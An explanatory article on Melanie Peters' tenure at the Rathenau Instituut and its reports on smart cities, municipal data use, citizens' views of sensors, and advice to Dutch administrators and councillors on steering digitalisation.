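# Melanie Peters' Rathenau Instituut on algorithms, smart cities and government use of data

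## Who was Melanie Peters, and what did her institute mean by public values?

Melanie Peters (1965–2021) directed the Rathenau Instituut, the publicly funded Dutch institute for technology assessment, from 2015 until her death on 11 August 2021. Technology assessment is research into the social, ethical and political effects of a technology, meant to inform democratic decisions about it. Under Peters, the institute published a series of reports on digitalisation, meaning the spread of data, sensors, algorithms and online platforms through services and public space, and the resulting social changes. Several dealt with Dutch municipalities, which were fitting streets with sensors and starting to use data in welfare and youth services.

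Sources differ on when in 2015 she started. Computable, a Dutch IT news site, gives 1 February, while the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2021* gives the end of the year.

### An institute that can advise but not regulate

In 1979 Gerhart Rathenau, a former director of the Philips research laboratory, chaired a government commission on the social effects of automation. The commission recommended that the Netherlands systematically monitor new technology. In 1986 the education minister, Wim Deetman, founded an organisation to do so, which later became the Rathenau Instituut.

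Under the decree quoted in *Urgent Upgrade* (Kool, Timmer and colleagues, 2017), the Rathenau Instituut contributes to public debate and political judgement on questions raised by science and technology, including their ethical, social, cultural and legal sides. It does this in particular for the two chambers of the Dutch parliament and for the European Parliament. Others can also ask for its help. The Association of Netherlands Municipalities (VNG) requested a report for local administrators in 2018 and, with the associations of councillors and council clerks, another for municipal councils in 2020.

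The institute's mandate is to inform. It cannot fine a company or order a municipality to switch a system off. Regulators such as the Dutch Data Protection Authority handle enforcement, and elected politicians make the choices. The institute does have an audience, and in 2021 alone it published thirteen reports and eight "Messages to Parliament" and held thirty-one dialogue sessions.

### What Peters said, and what her researchers wrote

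Research teams wrote the reports, and Peters wrote the forewords. Linda Kool, Jelte Timmer, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est wrote *Urgent Upgrade* (in Dutch, *Opwaarderen*). Van Est also wrote *Valuable digitalisation* (2018), a report for local administrators, with de Bakker and six others. Das, Faasse and colleagues wrote *Raad weten met digitalisering* (2020) for councils; its title is a pun, since *raad* means "council" and *raad weten met* means knowing how to cope with something. As director, Peters was responsible for what the institute published and presumably agreed with most of it, but the findings and the lists of values are the teams' work, and her own views are the ones she signed or said aloud.

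Her forewords tend to start from ordinary objects. In 2017 she contrasted the diary she once kept under lock with an e-reader that tracks which passages interest its owner. In 2020 she described the shared electric scooters she noticed during a summer holiday at home. They were quiet, took up less room than cars and were easy to find with an app, but people left them across pavements and driveways. She asked whether the convenience outweighs the nuisance, and whether it is acceptable that riders give up data as well as money. She called these political questions, and saw an important role for the municipal council wherever digitalisation affects the public interest.

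In her 2018 foreword, Peters urged municipalities to experiment with the technology together. She also told them to ask what problem a data system solves and whether it is good for public wellbeing.

She went further in a Computable interview about *Urgent Upgrade*, arguing that government can leave much of the work to other parties but stands firm for public values. Legislators cannot write laws that cover inventions in advance, but society has agreed on certain values and may expect inventions to develop within them. Companies therefore share this responsibility, especially when they are best placed to judge the effects of what they make. She drew on her time at Shell, where staff knew more about the company's substances than anyone else and so, in her view, had to inform and protect the company's workers and others.

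The analogy is imperfect because a chemical company can test a substance for toxicity, while a platform's effects on a city depend on how millions of people use it. Peters said she did not know whether the large platforms wanted a public role, but she did not propose to wait for their goodwill. She gave the example of Amsterdam, where only Airbnb knew how many rooms its users were letting. The company replied that it was not a hotel. The city relied on its powers over public order, and Peters thought the city was right to use the rules it already had.

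In the interview, Peters also stressed what she called the human scale. A resident whose permit application is rejected wants to know who will explain the decision. She said technology should support that conversation, and that being heard often matters more to people than getting their way. She raised the same concern with the institute's researchers, asking whether everyone can take part in the digital society and whether everyone benefits from the knowledge economy, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *In Memoriam Melanie Peters*.

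### *Urgent Upgrade* and the seven values

*Urgent Upgrade* began with a motion in the Dutch Senate. In September 2014, Senator Gerkens of the Socialist Party asked for an inquiry into whether the Netherlands should have a committee to advise on the ethics of a digital society. About a year earlier, the newspaper NRC had reported on documents from Edward Snowden about the Dutch intelligence services.

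Kool and colleagues concluded that the senators were right to worry, but that a committee would not solve the problem because politicians and companies might leave the hard questions to it and wait. Their main finding was that government, business and civil society were not adequately equipped to protect public values and human rights as digitalisation advanced. Privacy and security had regulators with growing powers and European law behind them, but the researchers found that comparable arrangements had yet to emerge for discrimination, autonomy, human dignity and the power of large platforms. They proposed a working group across ministries, stronger regulators, a national agreement with business and civil society, a public debate, and regular debates in both chambers of parliament.

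Many of the problems they describe involve algorithms, the sets of steps that computers follow to turn data into results such as risk scores or search rankings. In older systems, a programmer decided beforehand what should happen in each situation, so people could trace how the system reached a result. Self-learning systems use statistical methods to derive their rules from data, which makes the reasons for a result much harder to reconstruct.

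The team sorted the problems under seven public values, a public value being something that a community wants government to pursue or protect. Each comes with real cases:

- Privacy covers more than data protection. In 2011 it emerged that Amsterdam would also use cameras meant for polluting lorries to find drivers with unpaid fines. Researchers call this function creep: data or equipment gathered for one purpose ends up serving another.
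- Autonomy is people's freedom to make their own choices. In an experiment reported in 2014, Facebook varied the number of positive and negative messages in users' news feeds and slightly shifted their mood, without their knowing.
- Safety and security became a physical matter once devices went online. The hacker Barnaby Jack showed in 2011 that he could take over a friend's insulin pump and make it deliver a fatal dose.
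- Control over technology can fail without any attacker. In the Berlin home of a computer scientist, one burnt-out smart lamp sent so many requests for a replacement that the home network collapsed, and the lights, heating and kitchen appliances stopped responding.
- Human dignity suffers when a system reduces a person to a data point. An American motorist lost his licence because facial recognition mistook him for someone else. He needed ten days to prove who he was.
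- Equity and equality concern discrimination and exclusion. One study found that women looking for work saw fewer online advertisements for senior posts than men with similar profiles.
- Balance of power includes the relation between citizen and state. The Dutch anti-fraud system SyRI combined data on fines, debts, benefits, education and integration to look for people abusing benefits. Citizens became easier for government to see through, while government became harder for citizens to see through.

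The list came from a literature review. The team searched for work on the ethics of eight technologies published since 2010, found about a hundred publications for each, kept the twenty to forty most relevant, and grouped the recurring themes. It deliberately looked for undesirable effects, so the seven values are a good checklist of what can go wrong, but not evidence of how often it does or which value Dutch residents care about most. Privacy and equal treatment are established rights, but the treaties do not name autonomy, control over technology or equal power relations, so the researchers had to derive these from rights the treaties do name.

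Peters used the term more loosely. In the interview she listed equal treatment, privacy, autonomy, human dignity and unequal power relations. In their obituary of her, her colleagues wrote of inclusivity, justice and civil rights.

### Why municipalities came into it

In 2015 Dutch municipalities took on youth care, along with further tasks in social support and in helping people into work. According to van Est and colleagues, the reasoning behind such transfers was that municipalities are closer to residents. Municipalities now made more decisions about vulnerable families and handled more sensitive information, so a poor choice about data could do a resident much more harm than a slow passport application.

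Responsibility for such choices is divided between the elected municipal council, which sets the policy limits and holds the administrators to account, and the mayor and aldermen, who run the municipality within those limits. A digital system that only carries out policy is therefore the aldermen's responsibility. Das and colleagues dispute that digital systems only carry out policy. Software that starts by supporting a care worker's decision may end up making it in practice, and whether that is acceptable is for the council to decide.

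The Rathenau Instituut's *The smart city in real life*, part of its study of the five largest Dutch cities, applies the common term "smart city" to cities that use data and smart IT in their governance and management. A technology counts as smart if it collects data about its surroundings through sensors, analyses the data without human help and responds. A simple example is a street light that comes on when someone walks past at night.

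The same example shows the data value chain, which consists of collecting data, analysing it and intervening on the basis of the result. The sensor detects movement, the software interprets it as a pedestrian, and the lamp lights up. Kool and colleagues use these steps to explain why privacy alone is too narrow a concern. Public debate had centred on collection since the 1970s. But discrimination tends to enter during analysis, when software puts people into categories, and autonomy comes under pressure during intervention, when a system steers what people do.

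Municipalities often test such systems in a living lab, a real street or district where government, companies, researchers and residents develop a solution together. Passers-by become part of the experiment whether they know it or not. Peters visited one at Stratumseind, a nightlife street in Eindhoven, where the authorities combined video, audio and social media data to anticipate trouble. She considered it a success because faces were unrecognisable in the footage, which protected privacy. Yet in the same interview she said that people also have a right not to be monitored. That is hard to reconcile with her view of the project, because hiding faces protects identity but still leaves everyone in the street under observation. People who feel watched may behave differently even if nobody knows their names.

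### Values to pursue and values to safeguard

*Valuable digitalisation* kept the seven values from *Urgent Upgrade* and added a second group. Van Est and colleagues distinguish the values a municipality actively pursues with digital tools from those it must safeguard while doing so. The values to pursue include efficient services and public trust in government's ability to solve problems; a robust local democracy with public support and social inclusion; a local economy that provides prosperity and jobs; and sustainability. Quality of life is the overarching value of the whole scheme. The original seven are the values to safeguard. They serve as conditions, so a change that makes a service faster but treats people less equally is not a straightforward improvement.

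A small case from Zuidhorn, near Groningen, shows how the two groups conflict. The municipality gave low-income parents paper vouchers for their children, which they could use in three shops and had to spend in one go. It then replaced the vouchers with a code on the parent's phone and a blockchain, a ledger shared across a network of computers. The service became more efficient, and parents could now go to twelve shops and spread their spending over the year. But the municipality also gained control it had never had with paper, because it could check where the money went and the system refused payments in the wrong kind of shop. The municipality could also have prescribed which products parents might buy. It decided against this, which was a judgment about how much autonomy a family on an allowance should have rather than a technical decision.

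The two groups overlap. Safety is on the list of values to safeguard, but at Stratumseind it was also the city's goal. Two years later, Das and colleagues put more weight on the trade-off between values. People sometimes choose safety over privacy, as with cameras in a nightlife street, and sometimes privacy over safety, for instance when a contact-tracing app would protect their health but reduce their control over their data. Which value should prevail depends on a person's convictions, and the institute left that decision to politicians. To help them make it, the institute offered local administrators ten "sightlines" in 2018 and councillors a five-step thinking framework in 2020.

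## What did the institute find in Dutch smart cities?

The institute's broadest study of smart cities covered the five largest in the Netherlands: Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague, Utrecht and Eindhoven. The researchers asked what the cities were doing with data and smart technology, how this affected public values such as privacy and autonomy, and how the municipalities were dealing with the effects. According to the institute, between March and June 2017 they held six interviews with people who ran or advised on the cities' projects and five with staff of civil society organisations critical of data-driven cities. They also read policy documents and attended ten meetings.

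Project leaders have reasons to present their work favourably, and the critics do not represent residents in general. The study is therefore better evidence of what the cities were trying to do and what worried insiders than of whether the projects worked.

### What the five cities were doing

Korthagen, Bunders and van Est write in *Data-driven cities* that the cities had three aims: making services and policy more efficient, innovating, and involving residents. Efficiency came up most often, and some of the projects were mundane. Utrecht used to inspect its water pumps every year. Its records showed that most worked perfectly, so the city replaced the few that did not and cut inspections to once every three years.

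Several cities were also trying out predictive policing, sending flexible teams to the neighbourhoods where past crimes suggested the highest risk. Previously, extra capacity had gone to the police officers who argued hardest for it. Crime reportedly fell, but Korthagen and colleagues don't compare the results with neighbourhoods the teams did not patrol.

Very few projects ran without human intervention. One was in Utrecht, where cameras counted the empty spaces in bicycle parking facilities, and signs and an app directed cyclists to the emptiest one. The city also ran a very small pilot in which software paid the rent or energy bills of people receiving help with debts.

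Cities struggled to involve residents. They had hoped people would build applications with municipal data, but many lacked the skills, and opening up the data took time and money. Rotterdam ended up releasing data only on request. Residents had more success when they started with a problem of their own. People living near the 's-Gravendijkwal, a busy Rotterdam road, measured air pollution with Friends of the Earth Netherlands and persuaded the city to ban lorries.

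### Which values came under pressure

Privacy came up in every interview, but the city staff did not want it to dominate the debate, because their projects mostly analysed groups and areas and rarely used personal data. The Rathenau Instituut's *Are smart-city practices putting pressure on public values?* also cites DATAstudio, an Eindhoven organisation, which pointed out that linking several group profiles can reveal a great deal about one person.

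Many of the other problems had little to do with privacy. Some municipalities were experimenting with risk profiles to decide how often a child should see the youth doctor, instead of calling in every child at the same fixed ages. If a child in the low-risk group turns out to be ill, it is unclear whether the municipal executive or the person who wrote the algorithm is responsible. Another project measured loneliness among older people by counting their social contacts, although the closeness of those contacts matters more to them. A system built to improve traffic flow will never suggest closing the city centre to cars.

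The gains were sometimes doubtful too. Westland stopped using data analysis to look for benefit fraud, while Zwolle said its system found just enough fraud to pay for itself.

Data collected in public space was another source of conflict. Amsterdam and Eindhoven were negotiating with companies over who owned it and who could use it. The companies had the means to store and analyse the data, which municipalities often lacked.

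### Eindhoven's street lighting

Lampposts have a power supply and stand in every street, so they can also carry sensors, advertisements, charging points and antennas for mobile networks. This is why companies such as Philips, Vodafone, KPN and Cisco were interested in them.

In 2014 Eindhoven invited tenders for its public lighting. The city wanted to promote itself as the "City of Light" and by 2030 to have a single smart grid that would also support other services. Philips Lighting and the construction company Heijmans won a fifteen-year contract, which allowed other parties to offer products and services over the grid.

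Van Est and colleagues describe how the contract divided control. The city still owned the masts and the land beneath them, while Philips and Heijmans managed the grid. The lamps sent their data to a Philips server, but the city could access these data at any time and take control of the grid if public interests were at risk. It had also ordered software and equipment that kept the transfer of data as open as possible.

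Van Est and colleagues doubted that the city would keep control in practice, even though its position looks strong. Philips was founded in Eindhoven but wanted to lead a world market. Decades of austerity had shrunk municipal budgets, and city governments feared falling behind economically, so a company's offer to run a public facility was tempting. A right to take over a grid is also of little use if only the supplier's staff know how to run it.

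The researchers compared such decisions to the building of London's sewers. People had previously collected human waste to use as manure. They argued over a plan to pipe it to the sea instead, until the "Great Stink" in the hot summer of 1858 settled the matter. The sewers removed the stench, but cities still use clean water to flush away useful raw materials. Van Est and colleagues expected choices about smart infrastructure to shape streets and squares for a similarly long time. The comparison fits masts and cables better than software, which a city can replace more easily if it has insisted on open standards.

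Karstens, Kool and van Est (2020) concluded in *Voeten in de aarde* that municipalities had to stand together and that national government should take the lead on smart city infrastructure. Otherwise a few large companies, such as Philips and Google, might control many of the networks. They report that Eindhoven and Amsterdam had already asked the interior ministry for national rules in a joint letter in 2017. Municipalities got a common position in late 2019, though from their own association, the VNG, rather than from national government. The VNG adopted five principles for data collected in public space. One is that collecting and using the data must not harm public values. Another is that the data are open unless the law, security risks or someone's rights over the data prevent it.

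Municipalities had some leverage of their own. In late 2017 Geonovum, an organisation that helps government use geographical data, drew up rules for sensors in public space. Marc de Vries, who helped write them, said municipalities had rules for billposting and fighting dogs but none for sensors. He said local government manages about 95% of public space, including the walls and cables that sensors need, and argued that it could use this position to claim ownership of the data. Geonovum's guidance offers model clauses for purchasing terms and grants, and a checklist for partnerships. De Vries also suggested a municipal sensor bylaw. Model clauses help most before a city signs a contract, but Eindhoven had issued its tender three years before Geonovum drew up the rules.

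### Why the lighting project stopped early

Karstens and colleagues followed four Eindhoven projects between 2017 and 2020. Two of them, the smart lighting grid and a project that collected data on young people's wellbeing, stopped during that time. The city had planned to run its lighting programme until 2030, but the project ended too early to show who would have controlled the grid.

Karstens and colleagues found economic, legal, social and administrative obstacles across the four projects. It was hard to make the projects profitable. Large companies wanted to scale up quickly but could not, while small ones often lacked the money to get through the first phase. Open data could make it even harder to profit, because a company that has paid to collect data loses its advantage if it must share them with everyone for free.

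Van Est and colleagues warned in 2018 that companies might gain too much from public infrastructure, but conditions that protect the public can also leave companies with too little reason to stay. Karstens and colleagues still considered Eindhoven's data principles a powerful means of getting companies to agree on how to manage infrastructure and reuse data, and did not think the city should have dropped its conditions. They recommended that partners commit for several years and that one party, preferably the municipality, clearly direct each project. In her foreword, Peters wrote that it was hard to get governments, companies and citizens to agree and keep agreeing.

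Dependence on suppliers remains a concern. Sweep, Rutten and Ruarus (2025), in *Digitalisering en Kwaliteit van Stedelijk Leven*, write that municipalities always need companies to build their digital services, and that a municipality that adopts a supplier's preferred technology is then tied to that supplier. They blame this partly on suppliers' reluctance to use open software. Their policy note gives no figures. It is also not independent confirmation, because one of the three works for Waag, an Amsterdam organisation that the institute had already interviewed as a critic in 2017.

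### Stratumseind: fewer fights, but also fewer visitors

The city worked with the police, pub owners, breweries and residents to reduce the roughly 800 incidents a year on Stratumseind, the nightlife street that Peters visited. The project manager, Tinus Kanters, explained the system in an interview for the institute's later study of sensors. Cameras counted visitors and represented them as anonymous points. The project also recorded noise, weather, rubbish and the amount of beer delivered to the pubs. It used an algorithm to try to predict fights two to three seconds before they broke out, based on the noise and the movement of the points.

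Kanters said that the noise analysis detected every brawl but also mistook some stag parties for fights. The police reported back on whether a fight had taken place, so that the algorithm could learn. The project also tried to calm people with orange light and the scent of oranges. The scent mixed with the smell of stale beer and kebab, which made its effect hard to measure.

Kanters cited a study by Eindhoven University of Technology that found fewer brawls on the street than four years earlier, and visitors said they felt safer. But he acknowledged that visitor numbers had also fallen. Fewer people would probably mean fewer fights even without sensors, so the figures do not show that the technology worked.

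The city kept more control here than over its street lighting, because it developed the algorithm itself and avoided depending on a single software supplier. It was less good at informing the public. In 2017 a few signs said there was a camera, but not how the data was analysed or used.

Karstens and colleagues argue that experimenting in living labs like this one makes sense when nobody can foresee all the risks, but only if people learn from the experiment. They point out that not every project had a clear end date, measurable goals or planned evaluations. On Stratumseind, researchers did examine the legal rules for sound cameras while the project was running, but a similar legal study for a digital platform on making homes more sustainable never got going.

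### Zuidhorn: starting with the technology

Zuidhorn's switch from paper vouchers to a blockchain gave parents more freedom and the municipality more control over spending. Before the switch, the municipality paid shops in advance without knowing whether parents ever used the vouchers there.

Erwin van der Maesen de Sombreff, the policy officer who started the project, said that the scheme needed an upgrade and that the municipality wanted to "do something with blockchain technology". The second reason starts from the tool, whereas Peters advised municipalities to start from the problem. The municipality did, however, intend to choose an ordinary digital system if blockchain added nothing. Van der Maesen de Sombreff was satisfied that it did add something, though an ordinary database could presumably have given parents the same freedom. The published account relies on his view and includes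 none from parents or shopkeepers, so it explains the municipality's choices better than it shows how families experienced them.

### What citizens thought of sensors

The institute heard from citizens more directly in 2019, when the national police asked how people viewed sensors used for security and quality of life. *Burgers en sensoren* (Snijders, Biesiot et al., 2019) covered more than the police. It reported that citizens and businesses owned about 1.5 million security cameras, while municipalities ran more than 3,000 surveillance cameras and the police ran 500 to 1,000.

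The researchers reviewed earlier studies and held six two-hour focus groups of eight people. They sought people of different ages and backgrounds, from cities and villages and from richer and poorer neighbourhoods, and grouped them by level of education so that everyone would feel free to speak. No participant knew the subject beforehand. The groups discussed scenarios involving body cameras, facial recognition, a shop without cashiers and a smart city. The English edition, *Citizens and sensors* (2020), makes clear that a study of 48 people can show how people reason about sensors but not what share of the Dutch population holds each view.

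Almost all participants' views of a technology depended on the situation. They accepted sensors more readily in crowded public places and situations that felt unsafe than in quiet streets and near the home. Most accepted body cameras on police officers and railway security staff, but nobody wanted them on pizza delivery drivers, who come to the front door and work for a commercial company. Many did not think noise or double-parked cars justified surveillance.

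People also attached conditions to their acceptance. They wanted clear information about what a sensor was for and what happened to the data. They wanted as little personal data as possible, good security and no discrimination. They did not want sensors to replace officers on the street, and they expected the police to act on what the sensors detected. An earlier Dutch study had concluded that people hardly cared whether surveillance worked, but these participants often raised the question. Snijders and colleagues turned the conditions into eight rules for the police, and found that people wanted other public bodies and companies to follow them too.

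By these standards, sensors are easier to justify on a busy nightlife street like Stratumseind than in most places, provided that people know what is going on. A smart lighting grid is harder to justify because it can also bring sensors to quiet residential streets. Some participants who had approved of separate sensors in public places changed their minds when they discussed a smart city that linked many of them, so a municipality cannot assume that residents who accept each sensor will also accept the network.

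More recent conversations suggest a gloomier mood. The institute is holding citizen dialogues about the digital future from 2025 to 2027. *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* (van Trigt, 2026) reports an interim assessment by project leader Willemine Willems, who found much unease and resistance. The participants of 2019 were more often ambivalent, and many would accept sensors if the authorities met their conditions. But they were discussing sensors for security and quality of life, while the current dialogues cover the latest digital developments in general. Municipalities therefore have reason to ask residents again, but the difference in tone does not show that people have turned against sensors in the street.

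## What did it advise local administrators and councillors to do?

When residents accept sensors on certain conditions, local administrators and councillors have to set and enforce those conditions. The Rathenau Instituut advised administrators in *Valuable digitalisation* (2018) and councillors in *Raad weten met digitalisering* (2020).

### Steering technology instead of waiting for it

Administrators can ignore a new technology, slow it down, support it or transform it, according to van Est and colleagues. Ignoring it is sometimes sensible because nobody can attend to everything, but it leaves the technology's form to the market. Slowing it down postpones the harm, but the municipality also misses opportunities. Supporting it brings the drawbacks along with the benefits. Van Est and colleagues therefore recommend transforming it, which means the municipality works out what kind of community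 it wants to be and steers the technology in that direction.

Government therefore encourages technology but also guides it, because it has to answer to the people who lose by an innovation as well as those who gain. The main example is the car. In 1967 the social democrat Joop den Uyl said that everyone was entitled to one. In 1972, the worst year, 3,264 people died on Dutch roads. These deaths barely affected the car industry's profits, so the pressure to act had to come from elsewhere, and bereaved families played a key part. Seat belts, speed limits, vehicle inspections, cycle paths and alcohol tests helped bring annual deaths down to 621 in 2015. Pieter van Vollenhoven, who chaired the Dutch Transport Safety Board, recalled that everyone had opposed everything, and that people had seen compulsory seat belts as a violation of human rights.

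The example is a good argument for steering, but it also shows that steering can come late. About 1,500 people died on the roads in 1955, and the annual toll more than doubled before it fell. Road deaths are also easy to count, whereas nobody keeps a similar count of families whom an algorithm wrongly labels as a risk, so a municipality may not notice that it needs to change course.

### The ten sightlines

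Van Est and colleagues turned their argument into ten "sightlines", two for each of five processes:

| Process | Sightlines |
|---|---|
| Assessing public values | 1. Clarify what digitalisation is useful for and where its limits lie. 2. Let public values guide both technological and social innovation. |
| Experimenting | 3. Experiment locally in public spaces. 4. Set ethical standards for living labs. |
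| Seizing opportunities | 5. Recognise the potential of digitalisation. 6. Innovate with large social changes in view, such as the response to climate change. |
| Mitigating risks | 7. Watch for risks along the whole data value chain. 8. Protect public values through debate, policy, technology and organisation. |
| Working and learning together | 9. Innovate jointly and learn from earlier IT projects. 10. Involve the public and be clear about the limits of participation. |

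Some of these recommendations, such as recognising the potential of digitalisation, are too general for an alderman to act on. Others are more specific.

The Rathenau Instituut advised administrators to state why they want a technology, which values it would serve and what limits they will put on it. Students in Delft, for example, built a robot that removed duckweed from the canals. The robot worked, but the duckweed grew because fertiliser from farms had enriched the water, so the city decided to tackle that cause instead. In Zuidhorn, the official behind the blockchain vouchers said that proposals to the municipal executive sometimes went back and forth ten times or more. The municipality solved this without technology, by removing checks and trusting its staff.

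Living labs need ethical rules to protect the passers-by who end up taking part. Van Est and colleagues write that experiments must not exclude people, remove their protections or expose them to unacceptable risks. They suggest that the VNG could set up an ethical review committee for research in public spaces, but do not say whether it could stop an experiment. Such a committee could have asked beforehand what would happen when Delft's Sensorcity trial ended. The project counted people in the city centre and linked the numbers to other data, such as shop revenue. According to alderman Ferrie Förster, residents had misgivings about privacy but agreed because the experiment was temporary. The city made it permanent after the results persuaded residents and shopkeepers.

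Van Est and colleagues also advise municipalities to learn from one another. A solution that works in one street often depends on local conditions, so it may fail elsewhere unless several places test it. They want each municipality to keep an overview of its experiments, and each living lab to plan from the start how it will share what it learns. They acknowledge that participants may not want to spend time on this, and that too much coordination can kill the enthusiasm that living labs depend on.

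Finally, administrators should be honest about how much influence residents will have. Zoetermeer consulted its residents about a proposed outlet mall without making clear whether they could reject it or only discuss the conditions for building it. Opponents organised themselves online and offline, the developer gave up, and the council voted to halt the project. Van Est and colleagues also summarise an international comparison of 22 online participation projects. These had more influence when organisers:

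- linked them to a specific decision or agenda;
- explained the process and its aim at the start;
- told participants what happened to their ideas;
- let people vote or set priorities instead of only signing a petition;
- recruited people through several channels;
- repeated the process and improved it.

Politicians must remain free to disagree with the outcome, because the people who take part rarely represent everyone. Van Keulen (2019), a co-author of the 2018 report, presented the same six lessons to Utrecht's municipal council and warned that online participation was not a quick fix.

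### Why councils rarely debated technology

For the 2020 report, Das and colleagues first spoke with experts, council clerks and support staff. They chose municipalities that differed in size, location and digital ambition, and searched the records of council and committee debates for keywords. They then interviewed councillors and aldermen and held focus groups. Two groups of councillors and five aldermen tried out the thinking framework. They list 28 people they spoke to, ten of them councillors. Councillors who agree to talk about digitalisation are probably more interested in it than most, and the report gives no figures from the keyword search. It therefore explains why councils avoided the subject better than it measures how often they did.

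The researchers found that councils hardly ever debated digital technology or its effects on society. Councillors' questions, often prompted by media reports, were usually about privacy. The executive would promise to follow data protection law and anonymise the data as far as possible, which satisfied most councillors. They tended to ask what the law allowed rather than what they wanted for their municipality. At a hearing of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a speaker also complained that people treat digitalisation as a technical subject, and that parliament and municipal councils pay it far too little attention.

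Das and colleagues give three explanations. Councillors were often unaware of the social effects, thought they lacked the technical knowledge, and saw digitalisation as carrying out policy, which is the aldermen's job. Aldermen shared that view and did not want councillors to take over their work.

At an information evening, one councillor said that smart doorbells did not interest him and that he would rather talk about safety in vulnerable neighbourhoods. Later that evening he learned that most of these doorbells also film the public road and that the footage goes to Amazon's servers in America. Knowing these consequences was enough, without technical training, to convince him that the council should debate the doorbells.

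The conversations with councillors and aldermen produced five proposals for organising the debate:

- The executive adds a "digitalisation paragraph" to proposals for the council, setting out the expected and possible effects and the available choices.
- It also writes a general vision on matters such as collecting data and using algorithms.
- Experts inform councillors at special evenings, perhaps with support from the VNG.
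- An independent "digitalisation council" advises the executive and the municipal council, much as local advisory councils already do on social support.
- One alderman takes responsibility for digitalisation and its consequences.

The digitalisation paragraph would probably make the most difference, because it would put the subject on the agenda even when no councillor thought to ask about it. But the executive would be assessing its own plans, which is a good reason to have independent advisers as well.

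### The thinking framework applied to youth care

The framework has five steps for councillors to follow. Das and colleagues demonstrate it with an example from youth care, where some municipalities were trying out using data to draw up risk profiles of families.

The Rathenau Instituut advised councillors to begin with the policy goal. The Dutch Youth Act, for example, emphasises prevention, so municipalities want to spot problems early, and they also hope to save money. A risk profile can combine care workers' records of diagnoses, treatment and debts with data on the parents' education and work. It can even include a neighbourhood's average energy use or crime figures. At this stage councillors should also ask whether they could reach the goal by other means.

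The next step is to establish what the council can influence. The law sets limits, and municipalities often buy youth care jointly, so many decisions happen elsewhere and councillors feel far removed from them. They still have six kinds of instrument, which Das and colleagues call "knobs":

- **Rights:** families can have the right to see their data, to know how the municipality uses it and to receive an explanation of any decision based on it.
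- **Rules:** the council can limit which data the municipality collects and what it uses algorithms for.
- **Initiative and development:** the municipality can build and run the system itself or hire someone else, which may be very undesirable with such sensitive data.
- **Money:** the council cannot control how each care worker spends the budget, but it can set conditions for buying care.
- **Organisation and procedures:** these include a help desk, an ombudsman, quality control and a way to correct mistakes.
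- **Supervision and enforcement:** the executive can agree to report to the council regularly and to measure whether the system works, what side effects it has and whether staff correct its errors.

Councillors then compare the benefits with the risks. Early help may keep children safer. But profiles intrude on privacy, can stigmatise or discriminate against certain groups, and may give parents the impression that the municipality distrusts them. They can also leave care workers less room for their own judgement.

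In the fourth step, councillors work out how each instrument would change these effects, and in the fifth they choose. They could forbid the use of data on ethnicity, religion or education and require algorithms that staff can explain. They could also decide what happens after the system identifies a group. In the Hart van Brabant region, for example, officials talk with representatives of such families about what would help them. Councillors could also reject the use of data altogether.

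The example makes an abstract subject easier to grasp, but a ban on ethnic data does not guarantee equal treatment, because a family's neighbourhood or income can reveal much of the same information. Das and colleagues warn that incorrect or incomplete data can have far-reaching consequences, but they give no figures on how often risk profiles are wrong. Without such figures, a council cannot tell how many children the system would help or how many families it would wrongly single out.

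### Saying no, and choosing between values

The two reports differ on whether a municipality can refuse an innovation. Van Est and colleagues conclude that politicians can "neither slow the pace of digitalisation nor ignore it". Yet they write that ignoring an innovation is sometimes sensible, and they describe how Amsterdam slowed one down. The city limited Airbnb rentals of flats to sixty days a year at the end of 2016 and cut the limit to thirty in early 2018. Das and colleagues ask councillors to consider alternatives at the outset. For example, a council could ask whether to give teenagers who hang around in the street something else to do before it installs smart lampposts to watch them.

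Both positions make sense at different scales. A municipality can't stop its residents from shopping online, but it can decide not to buy a system for profiling families. The 2020 advice is more useful for that kind of decision, because a councillor who believes digitalisation is unstoppable may never think of voting against a particular project.

The framework does not rank the values, which is a harder problem. Das and colleagues ask how much stigmatisation is acceptable to make children safer, but leave the answer to each councillor. They reason that choices about technology are democratically legitimate only if the elected council guides them. If an unelected institute ranked the values, it would be making part of those choices itself.

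The objection is that this leaves the hard cases undecided. Two councillors could go through all five steps, agree on every likely effect of the risk profiles and still vote differently. A majority could also accept harm that falls mostly on a small group of families with little political influence. The framework's second step includes legal limits, which prevent some of this because a council cannot vote away the ban on discrimination, but many harmful projects are lawful. The institute could have left the ranking to politicians and still suggested minimum conditions, such as not acting on risk profiles until the municipality knows how often they are wrong.

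Councillors in the focus groups said that the framework gave them guidance, but that they found it difficult to map all the effects on their own. Das and colleagues suggest that councillors fill it in together, with help from residents, experts and other municipalities. The focus groups tested whether councillors could use the framework, but did not examine whether it led to better decisions.

### What municipalities did with the advice

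The clearest use of the institute's advice came a year later, when Halink and Bartelink (2021), in *Digitalisering in beeld*, gave councillors two cards with questions about digital technology and a map of relevant values. One question repeats the idea of a digitalisation paragraph, and another is whether the municipality will keep ownership of data from smart street lights. The map has nine clusters of values, compared with the institute's seven. Six, including freedom, loyalty and hierarchy, come from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, and the three practical ones are continuity, quality and usefulness. Like the institute, Halink and Bartelink leave councillors to rank the values.

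In the foreword, Bahreddine Belhaj cites the 2020 finding that councillors rarely discuss digitalisation. Belhaj chaired the Dutch association of councillors and was one of the ten councillors on the institute's list. The interior ministry, the VNG and several professional associations commissioned the cards through a joint programme. The advice therefore reached the organisations that had asked for it, but this does not show how many councillors have used the cards.

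Some municipalities have since taken steps that resemble the institute's proposals, although they may have had other reasons:

- Beuningen's council adopted a policy on AI and algorithms for 2025 to 2028, Gemeente Beuningen's *AI- en Algoritmebeleid 2025* (2025), which is close to the proposed vision.
- Groningen has a committee that advises on new data technologies and takes suggestions from the council, much like a digitalisation council. It had issued two opinions by November 2024, according to Rekenkamer Groningen's *Rekenkamerbrief verkenning algoritmen* (2024).
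- Dordrecht's council received a briefing on digitalisation and algorithms from Dekker-Abdulaziz, in *Digitalisering in de gemeenteraad*.

The VNG has moved in the same direction as the 2018 report. Its 2020 agenda mainly asked municipalities to interpret and reflect on digitalisation. Under its *Digitale Agenda Gemeenten 2028* (2024), municipalities want to steer technology actively and protect public values, as Computable's *Gemeente eist leidende rol op bij digitalisering* (2024) reported. Van Brederode's *Collectivisering Digitalisering* (2025) proposed that municipalities manage AI, cloud services and digital security together, which goes further than sharing lessons from living labs.

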